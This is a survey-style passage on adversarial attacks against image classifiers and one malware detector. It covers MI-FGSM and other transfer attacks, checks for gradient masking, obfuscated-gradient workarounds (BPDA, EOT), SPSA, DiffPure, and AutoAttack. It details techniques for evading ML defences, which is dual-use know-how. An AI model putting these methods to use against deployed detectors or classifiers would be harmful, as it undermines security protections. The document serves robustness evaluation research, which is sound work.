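Their other results show that perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so its perturbation is about as long as the L∞ limit allows, yet it fooled Inception v4 far less often than MI-FGSM did. They also ran versions of all three attacks that limit the L2 norm directly. The one-step version uses its whole L2 budget, so the momentum version's perturbations cannot be longer. With momentum, examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 67.6% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the one-step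 attack and 39.9% for the iterated attack without momentum. Size may still explain part of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM. Rescaling I-FGSM's perturbations to the same length as MI-FGSM's would help settle this.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, tested a related idea more directly. They proposed that an adversarial example transfers better if the loss around it is flat. The intuition is that a broad peak probably stays high when another model's loss has a slightly different shape, while a narrow one may vanish. They added a penalty for steep gradients near the example and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The penalty raised the average success rate on other models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM.

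Changing the attack and measuring the effect is better evidence than observing that two properties occur together. But Ge and colleagues checked flatness only by plotting the loss around individual images, and they acknowledge that little theory supports the link between flatness and transfer. The experiment also doesn't show that momentum works by finding flat regions. If momentum worked that way, we might expect the penalty to add less to MI-FGSM than to I-FGSM, but it added more.

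A third line of work concerns the sign function. A sign step has the same length however close the attack is to a peak, so the attack may not converge even on a simple concave loss. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) replaced the sign with a scaling for each pixel based on past momentum, and proved that their version, AdaMI, converges if the loss is concave. When examples were made on ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255, those from AdaMI fooled Inception v3 38.4% of the time and those from MI-FGSM 36.8%. The small gain suggests that poor convergence isn't the main limit on how well MI-FGSM's examples transfer.

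### When MI-FGSM is a white-box attack

MI-FGSM needs a gradient at every step, so it is always a white-box attack on the model used to compute the gradients. It is a black-box attack only when the attacker submits the resulting images to another model. Dong and colleagues report both kinds of results in their tables and mark the white-box ones with an asterisk.

Other papers are less clear. A table may have a column headed "MIM" or "MI-FGSM" next to one for PGD, and a reader who knows the attack for its transfer results may assume the column reports a black-box test. The MI-FGSM result quoted earlier for adversarial distributional training is white-box, while those for the bit-plane network come from transfer attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, can add to the confusion because it counts a white-box method as black-box if its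 inventors tested it in a black-box setting.

The paper should name the source model. If it doesn't, the reported accuracy can help indicate whether MI-FGSM was run as a white-box or a transfer attack. Accuracy under white-box MI-FGSM is usually close to accuracy under PGD, while a transfer attack often leaves an adversarially trained network only a little less accurate than it is on unaltered images.

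As a white-box attack, MI-FGSM adds little to a well-run PGD test. It has no random start, so repeating it gives the same example. With $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, a pixel value reaches its limit only if every step goes in the same direction, and more iterations make each step shorter. The best network in the paper on adversarial distributional training kept 1.1 points more accuracy under MI-FGSM than under 20-step PGD. White-box results in a "MIM" column therefore mostly repeat the evidence from PGD and don't measure transfer.

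### Later attacks and what they cost

Researchers have since developed many transfer attacks, often by changing one part of MI-FGSM or I-FGSM. Some transform the image before computing each gradient, for example by randomly resizing and padding it. Others average gradients from nearby points, attack the network's internal features or retrain the source model.

Zheng and colleagues implemented 30 transfer attacks in a common program based on I-FGSM, so that the attacks differ only in the parts their inventors changed. They found a clear rise in success over about seven years. The best untargeted attack was SIA, which applies several transformations to a single image. Of the 98 pairs of methods they tested, the best was SIA with the logit averaging of Dong and colleagues, which had an average success rate of 78.5%. Some newer attacks still use momentum, including one from 2023 that combines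 several source models.

Although the attacks run in a common program, they use different amounts of computation. MI-FGSM computes one gradient at each step, while PGN, the full attack that Ge and colleagues built on their penalty, computes 40, two at each of 20 random points. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, MI-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 51.0% of the time, and PGN examples fooled it 90.6% of the time.

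*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, argues that comparing transfer attacks after the same number of iterations is misleading. An attacker wants the highest success rate within the time available, and an attack with faster iterations can run more of them in that time. The review reports that some attacks achieve higher success rates when compared at equal run time.

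Tao and colleagues report run times and success rates for several attacks. All the attacks used ten steps, a budget of 8/255 and ResNet-34 as the source model. The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the attack shifts the images' statistics. Higher values usually mean more visible changes. NCS is a recent momentum-based attack, and AdaNCS is NCS with the same scaling as AdaMI.

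| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (%) | Run time (seconds) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6 | 20.7 | 11.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| NCS | 62.8 | 288.4 | 60.7 |
| AdaNCS | 64.5 | 278.5 | 63.5 |

Momentum raised success by 16 points and added almost no running time. NCS added another 26 points but took nearly 14 times as long. MI-FGSM could run almost 140 steps in that time, but more steps alone would probably not close the gap. Dong and colleagues found that its transfer success stays roughly level as the number of steps increases to ten.

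Adding source models would be a better use of the time. In tests by Ge and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled ResNet-101 49.0% of the time with Inception v3 as the only source and 66.8% with three sources. PGN reached 81.2% with one source, but it computed 40 gradients per step, compared with three for MI-FGSM with three sources. MI-FGSM is therefore still a good choice for a quick test, but a tester who can use more computation has much stronger options.

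Strong white-box attacks don't work well as transfer attacks. In the same experiments by Tao and colleagues, AutoAttack's examples fooled Inception v3 20.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as I-FGSM's.

Attacks with the same L∞ budget can also change images by different amounts, as measured by FID. MI-FGSM's examples differ more from the originals than I-FGSM's do, and those of the strongest attacks differ most. This fits the idea that larger perturbations transfer better, but the attacks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

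### Current robust models

Most of these success rates are for networks without a strong defence. The results are very different in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tested transfer and query attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The study used 5,000 images, a maximum perturbation of 4/255 and, for most transfer attacks, a WideResNet-50-2 with standard training as the source. MI-FGSM changed the predicted label for more than 40% of the images on an undefended ResNet-50.

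The table gives success rates on seven defended networks. Salman and colleagues trained the first three with standard adversarial training. The other four are larger, and Liu and colleagues trained them with extensive pre-training and data augmentation. LGV is a newer transfer attack that uses many variants of the source model, and Square is a query attack that makes random square-shaped changes. Of the four attacks, only AutoAttack has white-box access.

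| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 1.28 | 2.27 | 20.58 | 50.53 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 1.68 | 2.92 | 16.05 | 43.84 |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman) | 1.34 | 2.58 | 15.09 | 42.87 |
| ConvNeXt-B (Liu) | 0.63 | 0.92 | 8.90 | 28.01 |
| Swin-B (Liu) | 0.37 | 0.91 | 8.71 | 27.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 0.49 | 1.07 | 8.56 | 25.95 |
| Swin-L (Liu) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 8.65 | 25.98 |

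On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded 26 times as often as MI-FGSM. The same small budget was enough for MI-FGSM against the undefended ResNet-50, so the budget can't be the main reason it failed against the defended one. Newer transfer methods barely helped against defended networks. LGV changed 87.39% of the labels on an undefended network but under 3% on every defended one.

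In a separate test, running MI-FGSM for five times as many iterations also made little difference, raising its success rate on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 10.52% to 12.67%. The higher starting rate suggests that this test used a perturbation budget larger than 4/255.

Changing the source model had a larger effect. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained source models, the average success rate on robust targets rose by 6.42 percentage points, with gains of at least 2 points for every attack except LGV and one other. The strongest example was BASES, which queries the target to adjust how much weight it gives each source model. Its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, still less than half of AutoAttack's. On the undefended ResNet-50, the same change lowered the average success rate by about 35 points.

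Gradients help explain this. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust target models had gradients more similar to those of robust source models than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same kind of training. Dong and colleagues already had this advantage in 2017, because two of their six source models were trained the same way as the target.

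A defence can also do well in a white-box test but comparatively badly against MI-FGSM. Djilani and colleagues tested a network that combines a robust model with an ordinary one and ranked second on the leaderboard under AutoAttack. Yet MI-FGSM fooled it more often than the older networks with standard adversarial training. The researchers suspect the ordinary component is responsible, because it resembles the source models that transfer attacks usually use.

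## The transfer attack as a check for gradient masking

MI-FGSM examples made on another model rarely fool a well-defended network, but researchers testing a defence also use them to check whether the white-box attack was working. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including training another network and making adversarial examples on it. If a transfer attack with the same perturbation budget fools a network more often than PGD does, PGD must have missed adversarial examples.

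The same check is more sensitive when applied to each image separately. Suppose PGD fools 50 images out of 100 and a transfer attack fools 14. If PGD failed on 6 of those 14, it missed at least 6 adversarial examples, even though it fooled far more images overall. Most papers report only the two totals, which don't show whether this happened.

When the white-box attack does worse than the transfer attack, researchers usually suspect gradient masking. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on the NIPS 2017 contest, explains why masking should leave a network open to transfer attacks. Masking leaves the boundaries between the classes in roughly the same place. An undefended network trained on the same data has similar boundaries and a usable gradient, so an attacker can use that gradient to choose the direction in which to change the input.

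The made-up one-pixel model from the discussion of PGD illustrates this. Its loss has a small peak at a change of +2, where the model is still correct, and the model makes a mistake only at changes below about −5.5. At the original image, the loss rises in the positive direction, so FGSM with a budget of 8 jumps to +8, where the loss is 0.1, down from 0.44 at the original image. On a source model without the peak, the gradient would point in the negative direction, so FGSM would produce a change of −8, which the first model misclassifies.

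### Masking learned in training

An early version of the check appears in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Its attack trained a substitute network on the target's predictions and made adversarial examples on the substitute. Up to 71.25% of them fooled a target trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, but the attack stopped working when the training budget was 0.3. The transferred perturbations were larger than those used to train the vulnerable target, so some may have succeeded because the target was not robust to perturbations of that size, not because of masking.

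Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, made the comparison at equal budgets and advised researchers always to test defences against both kinds of attacker. They re-tested an ImageNet network, an Inception v3, that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Its training examples came from Step-LL, a one-step attack towards the least likely label $y_{LL}$:

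$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y_{LL})\right).$$

The network withstood one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Because iterative examples transfer poorly, its creators expected it to be safe from black-box attackers.

The table shows error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the strongest of 20 transfer attacks.

| Training of Inception v3 | No attack | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack |
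|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Step-LL examples | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Ensemble, two other models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, three other models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

For the network trained on Step-LL examples, the white-box attack raised the error rate by less than 5 points, while the best transfer attack raised it by almost 19. White-box Step-LL therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 14% of the images.

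Tramèr and colleagues explain how training can produce this result. Adversarial training is supposed to lower the loss at the worst permitted perturbation, but here it lowers the loss only at the perturbation that Step-LL finds. The network can achieve that by becoming robust, or by bending its loss so sharply near each image that Step-LL picks a bad direction. In the second case,

$$L(x_{\text{Step-LL}},y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y).$$

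Several measurements support this explanation. On the ordinary network, Step-LL reached 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 7% on the defended one. The cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the defended one. The defended network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), unlike in defensive distillation, where the gradient vanishes. But it was a poor guide to the loss farther from the input. Examples made on the defended network also transferred less well to other models. They fooled an undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

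A small change to the white-box attack got past the masking. Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget for a random step and the other half for a Step-LL step from the new position, which raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so the first gradient was less useful than a random direction. The transfer attack's 40.8% was enough to expose the masking, but the 64.8% result shows that it was still far too low an estimate of the error rate under attack.

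The proposed remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which also trains the network on examples made on other models. The network can't weaken those examples by distorting its own loss. A network trained this way with three other models passed the check, since white-box Step-LL now did better than every transfer attack. Its gradients were also more informative, as Step-LL reached 18% of the highest known loss. But iterative attacks and the attack with a random step fooled it about as often as they had fooled the older network. The check correctly showed that the gradients had improved, but one-step attacks were too weak to measure robustness.

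### Masking built into the design

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that follows from the design of the defence instead of emerging in training. They describe three kinds and a way around each:

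- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defence normally to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random changes to the image or the network. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws.
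- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. Rewriting the image in terms of another variable can avoid differentiating through that loop.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not contradict their claims.

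A transfer attack had already shown signs of a problem in thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences. The method replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This step has no useful derivative, so the designers built an iterative attack for it. They also combined the encoding with adversarial training. At a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, their CIFAR-10 network kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training without the encoding. As with Inception v3, the transfer attack revealed the problem but showed only a fraction of its size.

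Athalye and colleagues list a stronger black-box attack as one of five warning signs of masked gradients. The other four are:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

They warn that these signs may not cover every case of masking, but many later papers use the list as a test that a defence can pass.

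### When the transfer attack does worse

The defence in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows none of the five signs of gradient masking. White-box PGD with 40 steps left 44.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while PGD examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network left 70.13%. One PGD step left 76.81%, and 100,000 random points around each remaining image produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy also fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, to 8.12% at 64/255. The paper concludes that the method does not use gradient masking.

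The transfer result adds little to that conclusion. A weak transfer attack will fool the network less often than the white-box attack whether or not the defence masks its gradients. White-box AutoAttack left the same network with 39.43% accuracy, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for over 5% of the images. The comparison with the transfer attack did not reveal this, because the 70.13% accuracy under that attack is far above both white-box figures.

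*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) also concludes that a defence does not obfuscate gradients because black-box attacks were weaker than white-box attacks. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) draws the same inference. In a more demanding comparison, it also found that AutoAttack, which includes a strong query attack, left the model with about the same accuracy as a strong gradient attack alone.

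A weak transfer attack can miss a large amount of gradient masking. On one adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 tested by Djilani and colleagues, white-box AutoAttack succeeded 26 times as often as transferred MI-FGSM examples. Even if masking had prevented 96% of AutoAttack's successes, it would still have succeeded slightly more often than the transfer attack.

How much confidence a passed check deserves depends on how often it would detect masking. Take an invented case in which half of all defences mask their gradients and the check detects 60% of those, with no false alarms. Of 100 defences, 50 mask. The check flags 30 of them and passes the other 20, along with the 50 that don't mask. So 20 of the 70 defences that pass, or 29%, still mask their gradients. In general, if a share $\pi$ of defences mask and the check detects a share $s$ of those, the share of passing defences that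 mask is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}.$$

This share is 44% with a weak transfer attack that detects only 20%, barely lower than the 50% we started with, and 9% with a strong one that detects 90%. Nobody knows the real values of $\pi$ or $s$, but a paper can raise $s$ by using a better transfer attack. If a paper reports only that some transfer attack did worse, $s$ could still be very low.

The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack, the white-box attack missed some adversarial examples, but gradient masking is only one possible cause. Mądry and colleagues saw this pattern in a CIFAR-10 network with no defence. Seven steps of white-box PGD left it with 4.1% accuracy, while seven-step examples made on an independently trained copy left it with 0.0%. The white-box attack may have needed different settings.

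### SPSA as the black-box attack

A query attack avoids the problem of finding a suitable source model. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates the gradient from the defended model's outputs. It draws $m$ random directions $v_j$, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and compares the loss a short distance $c$ to either side of the image:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+c\,v_j,y)-L(x-c\,v_j,y)}{2c}\,v_j.$$

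The attack then follows $\hat{g}$ the way PGD follows the true gradient. It can work on a model without a usable derivative, as long as the loss changes measurably over the distance $c$. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares SPSA with FGSM, PGD and Step-LL to decide which defences mask their gradients. It reports signs of masking in feature scattering, the defence whose high accuracy under PGD fell sharply under other attacks.

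But SPSA can get stuck where PGD does, because it only smooths out bumps that are small compared with $c$, the distance either side of the image at which it measures the loss. In the one-pixel model, measuring 1 unit either side of the original image gives a slope of +0.08, the same as the true gradient, so the attack climbs towards the harmless peak. At a distance of 6, the loss is 0.27 on the right and 0.80 on the left, so the estimate points towards the adversarial examples.

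The MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing had many such bumps. SPSA, with a batch size of 8,192 and 200 iterations (about 1.6 million evaluations of the network per image), reduced its accuracy to 54.1%. Default PGD reduced it only to 70.6%, so the check would have exposed the white-box attack as inadequate. But PGD with more and larger steps reduced it to 39.0%. A paper that reported this stronger result would have passed the check, even though 10,000 random restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0%, 34 points lower.

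The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where logit squeezing had 13.6% accuracy under SPSA, again between its accuracy under default PGD and under the stronger version. SPSA also reduced the adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy further than default PGD did, to 92.9% compared with 95.2%. That network was truly robust, so the result is mainly evidence that the default settings were weak.

### Choosing the source model

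Whether a transfer attack exposes gradient masking can depend on the source model. Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow and a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways each, then tested adversarial examples from all six on independently trained targets. The table shows the accuracy of two wide targets at a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD took seven steps.

| Source model | FGSM on the FGSM-trained target | PGD on the FGSM-trained target | PGD on the PGD-trained target |
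|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 95.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Narrow, ordinary training | 64.5 | 67.6 | 86.4 |
| Narrow, FGSM training | 93.6 | 51.7 | 86.8 |
| Narrow, PGD training | 69.1 | 67.4 | 72.1 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 53.7 | 56.5 | 86.0 |
| Wide, FGSM training | 92.2 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| Wide, PGD training | 72.8 | 71.6 | 64.2 |

The FGSM-trained target correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images and 95.1% of images altered by white-box FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues call this kind of result label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to make its examples, and the network learns to recognise traces of that process.

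FGSM examples made on an undefended source model expose the problem, reducing the target's accuracy to 53.7%. Examples made on a copy with the same FGSM training barely expose it, leaving accuracy at 92.2%, probably because the copy's gradients have the same fault as the target's. A tester who used only that copy could conclude that even an attacker with a very similar model would fail.

For the PGD-trained target, the ranking is reversed, and only attacks from the PGD-trained copy come close enough to the white-box figure for a meaningful comparison. If masking had weakened the white-box attack and left accuracy at 75%, attacks from the copy would have revealed the problem, but attacks from the undefended networks would not.

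A tester needs at least an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both with the target's architecture and training data. A copy with the same defence is worth adding, as long as it isn't the only source of attacks. Mądry and colleagues chose copies with the same architecture because attacks transferred from them were likely to be the hardest to withstand.

An attacker in the real world may not have such close copies. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises most transfer studies for using source and target models with overlapping training data, because this gives the attacker more knowledge than a true black-box setting allows. This is a fair objection to estimates of real-world risk, but not to the check for masking, where the tester wants to find as many missed adversarial examples as possible. A passed check is more convincing when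 the attacker has had every advantage.

The attack used on the source model also matters. As a white-box attack, PGD with the margin loss left the PGD-trained target with 46.8% accuracy, about as low as with cross-entropy. When Mądry and colleagues made the examples on the PGD-trained copy, the target's accuracy was 78.7% with the margin loss and 64.2% with cross-entropy. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, plain FGSM transferred better than any iterative attack they tried, and the random first step that had worked so well in the white-box setting made transfer worse. Attacking three source models at once gave them no advantage over attacking the best single one. MI-FGSM benefited from several sources in experiments by Dong and colleagues, so it is worth testing with both one source and several.

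An evaluation that uses several sources and attacks should report the strongest result on each image, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The defence that won the NIPS 2017 contest had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but some of the submitted attacks reduced its accuracy to as little as 11.8%.

### DiffPure under transfer attack

A transfer attack with a well-chosen source was an early sign of problems with DiffPure, a defense that *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced. DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. This is meant to also remove any adversarial perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier.

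In the original tests, DiffPure kept higher accuracy under the query attack Square than under white-box AutoAttack. The paper presents this as direct evidence that gradient masking does not explain DiffPure's robustness. AutoAttack examples transferred from the unprotected classifier also lowered accuracy less than white-box attacks did.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, then ran 23 transfer attacks against nine defences on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives error rates for some of them. NRP is another defence that cleans the image with a network before classifying it. PI is similar to MI-FGSM but looks ahead before computing each gradient. CDA trains a network to generate the perturbations, and RFA uses an adversarially trained source model.

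| Attack | Undefended DenseNet-121 | NRP | DiffPure | L∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 78.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7 | 49.4 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| PI | 92.1 | 93.3 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 26.0 |
| RFA | 77.7 | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 |

DiffPure would have looked fairly robust if tested only with PGD and MI-FGSM from an ordinary source model, but CDA and RFA fooled it on most images. RFA was also the only one of these attacks to do much harm to the adversarially trained network, although it was the weakest of the five against the undefended one.

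No single attack was best against every defence. CDA did well against DiffPure but worse than no attack against NRP, and PI did the reverse. Zhao and colleagues note that NRP was trained on smooth perturbations like CDA's. They suggest that DiffPure's random noise cannot remove the more structured patterns that CDA and RFA produce.

They conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security. Their experiment does not prove this on its own, because it has no white-box result at the same budget as the transfer attack. That budget was 16/255, four times the L∞ limit of 4/255 used in DiffPure's original ImageNet tests, and a defence that fails at 16/255 may still hold at 4/255.

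Better white-box attacks later confirmed the suspicion. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the original gradients, which came from a memory-saving method that depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient through the purification process, averaged it over many random draws and ran PGD for many steps. This left 45.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.29% in the original paper and 51.13% in the 2023 re-evaluation. The original white-box attack had missed adversarial examples for about a quarter of the images, and the comparison with Square had not revealed this.

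### Agreement between attacks in a malware defence

Researchers still treat similar results from different attacks as proof that a defence works. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a defence for a detector that classifies Windows programs from 2,381 numerical features. The defence runs the detector ten times with random units switched off to estimate the detector's uncertainty. The less certain the detector is, the more coarsely the defence rounds the features and the more weight it gives to other data from the file.

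Gradient attacks evaded the detector 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. Two query attacks, Square and HopSkipJump, succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, and BPDA combined with EOT succeeded 31.5% of the time. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi infer from the consistency of these results that the detector's robustness is genuine and not due to gradient masking.

However, the attacks could fail equally often for different reasons. Rounding can shatter gradients and random units make them stochastic, so the gradient attacks may have failed because of masking. The query attacks were limited to 5,000 and 3,000 queries per sample and may have run out. Elsewhere in the paper, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi suggest that the defence does well against one gradient attack because the defence's rounding disrupts the gradient, which would be masking.

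BPDA with EOT is more relevant evidence because it approximates the gradient through the rounding and averages over the random units. It is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients, although the paper lists it with the black-box attacks. It used at most 50 queries per sample, and the paper doesn't report whether its success rate had stopped rising by then.

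## Defences that passed such tests and were tested again

A network can keep much of its accuracy under white-box PGD and almost all of it on transferred MI-FGSM examples, yet have hardly any robustness. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reported that its best CIFAR-10 network kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD and 88.5% on MI-FGSM examples made on another model. When Croce and Hein attacked a network that Mustafa and colleagues had released, its accuracy fell to 0.28%.

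### Keeping the classes apart

Mustafa and colleagues defended their network by training it to keep the features of different classes far apart. As an attacker changes an image within the budget, the features that a layer computes from it vary within some region. If the regions for images of different classes never overlap, no permitted perturbation can make later layers confuse one class with another.

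Each class $j$ has a prototype $w_j$, a vector that the network learns during training. For an image with features $f$ and correct label $y$, and with $k$ classes in total, the extra loss is

$$\|f-w_y\|_2-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|f-w_j\|_2+\|w_y-w_j\|_2\Big).$$

The first term of the loss pulls the image towards its own prototype. The others push it away from the remaining prototypes and push the prototypes apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied this loss, together with cross-entropy, at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet. Under their PGD attack, accuracy was 0.01% without the new loss, 13.56% with it at the deepest of the three layers and 27.23% with it at all three. Adding PGD adversarial training raised this to 46.7%.

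They argue that a network is safe if the margin between classes is more than twice the distance that an attack can move the features. But the loss doesn't limit that distance. Suppose two classes have prototypes at 0 and 10 on a line, and an image of the first class has the feature 1. The loss is $1-(9+10)=-18$. An attack that can move the feature by 6 takes it to 7, which is closer to the wrong prototype. If the network multiplies all its features and prototypes by 10, the loss falls to −180, but the attack can now move the feature by 60 and still succeeds. Training can therefore lower this loss without making the network more robust.

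### The tests in the original paper

Mustafa and colleagues used five white-box attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. The three iterated sign attacks took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ at a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, and C&W took 1,000 steps. For the transfer attacks, they ran the same five methods on a VGG-19. The table gives the accuracy of the network with PGD adversarial training, which classified 91.9% of unaltered images correctly.

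| Attack | White-box | Transfer from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.9 | 88.5 |
| I-FGSM | 46.0 | 88.3 |
| C&W | 51.8 | 88.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.3 | 88.5 |
| PGD | 46.7 | 88.8 |

Mustafa and colleagues gave three reasons for ruling out gradient masking. Iterated attacks did better than FGSM, black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. The network therefore passed three of the checks that Athalye and colleagues had recommended.

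Their own comparison with Mądry and colleagues' network shows that the second check can establish little. In a separate transfer test, that network kept 43.7% accuracy under white-box PGD and between 49.8% and 66.7% on examples transferred from other models. The network with separated classes kept 49.1% and between 71.7% and 88.8%, respectively. Both passed the check, but the network with separated classes later collapsed, despite having the larger gap between white-box and black-box accuracy.

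The white-box attack also took only ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which together cover half the width of the permitted region. PGD therefore could not cross the region from a random start near one edge. I-FGSM, which starts in the middle, did slightly better than PGD.

Mustafa and colleagues also adapted the attack to their defence by adding the prototype loss to its objective. This lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%. The paper sets its iterated attacks to ten steps, so the adapted attack probably also ran for too few steps.

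### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the result would not depend on how well a tester chooses the settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of the nine most probable wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat near the current image and moves towards it. It also tries nine targets, with 100 steps each.
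- Square, the query attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

The settings are the same for every model and dataset. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Auto-PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and shortens them as the search goes on. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement:

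$$z=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+0.75\,(z-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the current step size and $\Pi$ is the same projection as in PGD. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87 and 93. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. At a budget of 8/255, four halvings would reduce the step from 16/255 to 1/255.

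The main benefit of this flexible step size is that nobody has to guess the right value in advance. It improves the average result only slightly. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes, giving each attack 100 steps and five starts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. The networks' average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, compared with 54.84% under the best fixed version.

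On most of the networks where Auto-PGD did worse than PGD with fixed steps, steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. Steps that long make PGD resemble a random search partly guided by the gradient, which can help when the gradient is misleading. Against the feature scattering defence, PGD reduced accuracy to 67.4% with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and to 57.3% with steps of $2\varepsilon$, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 62.0%.

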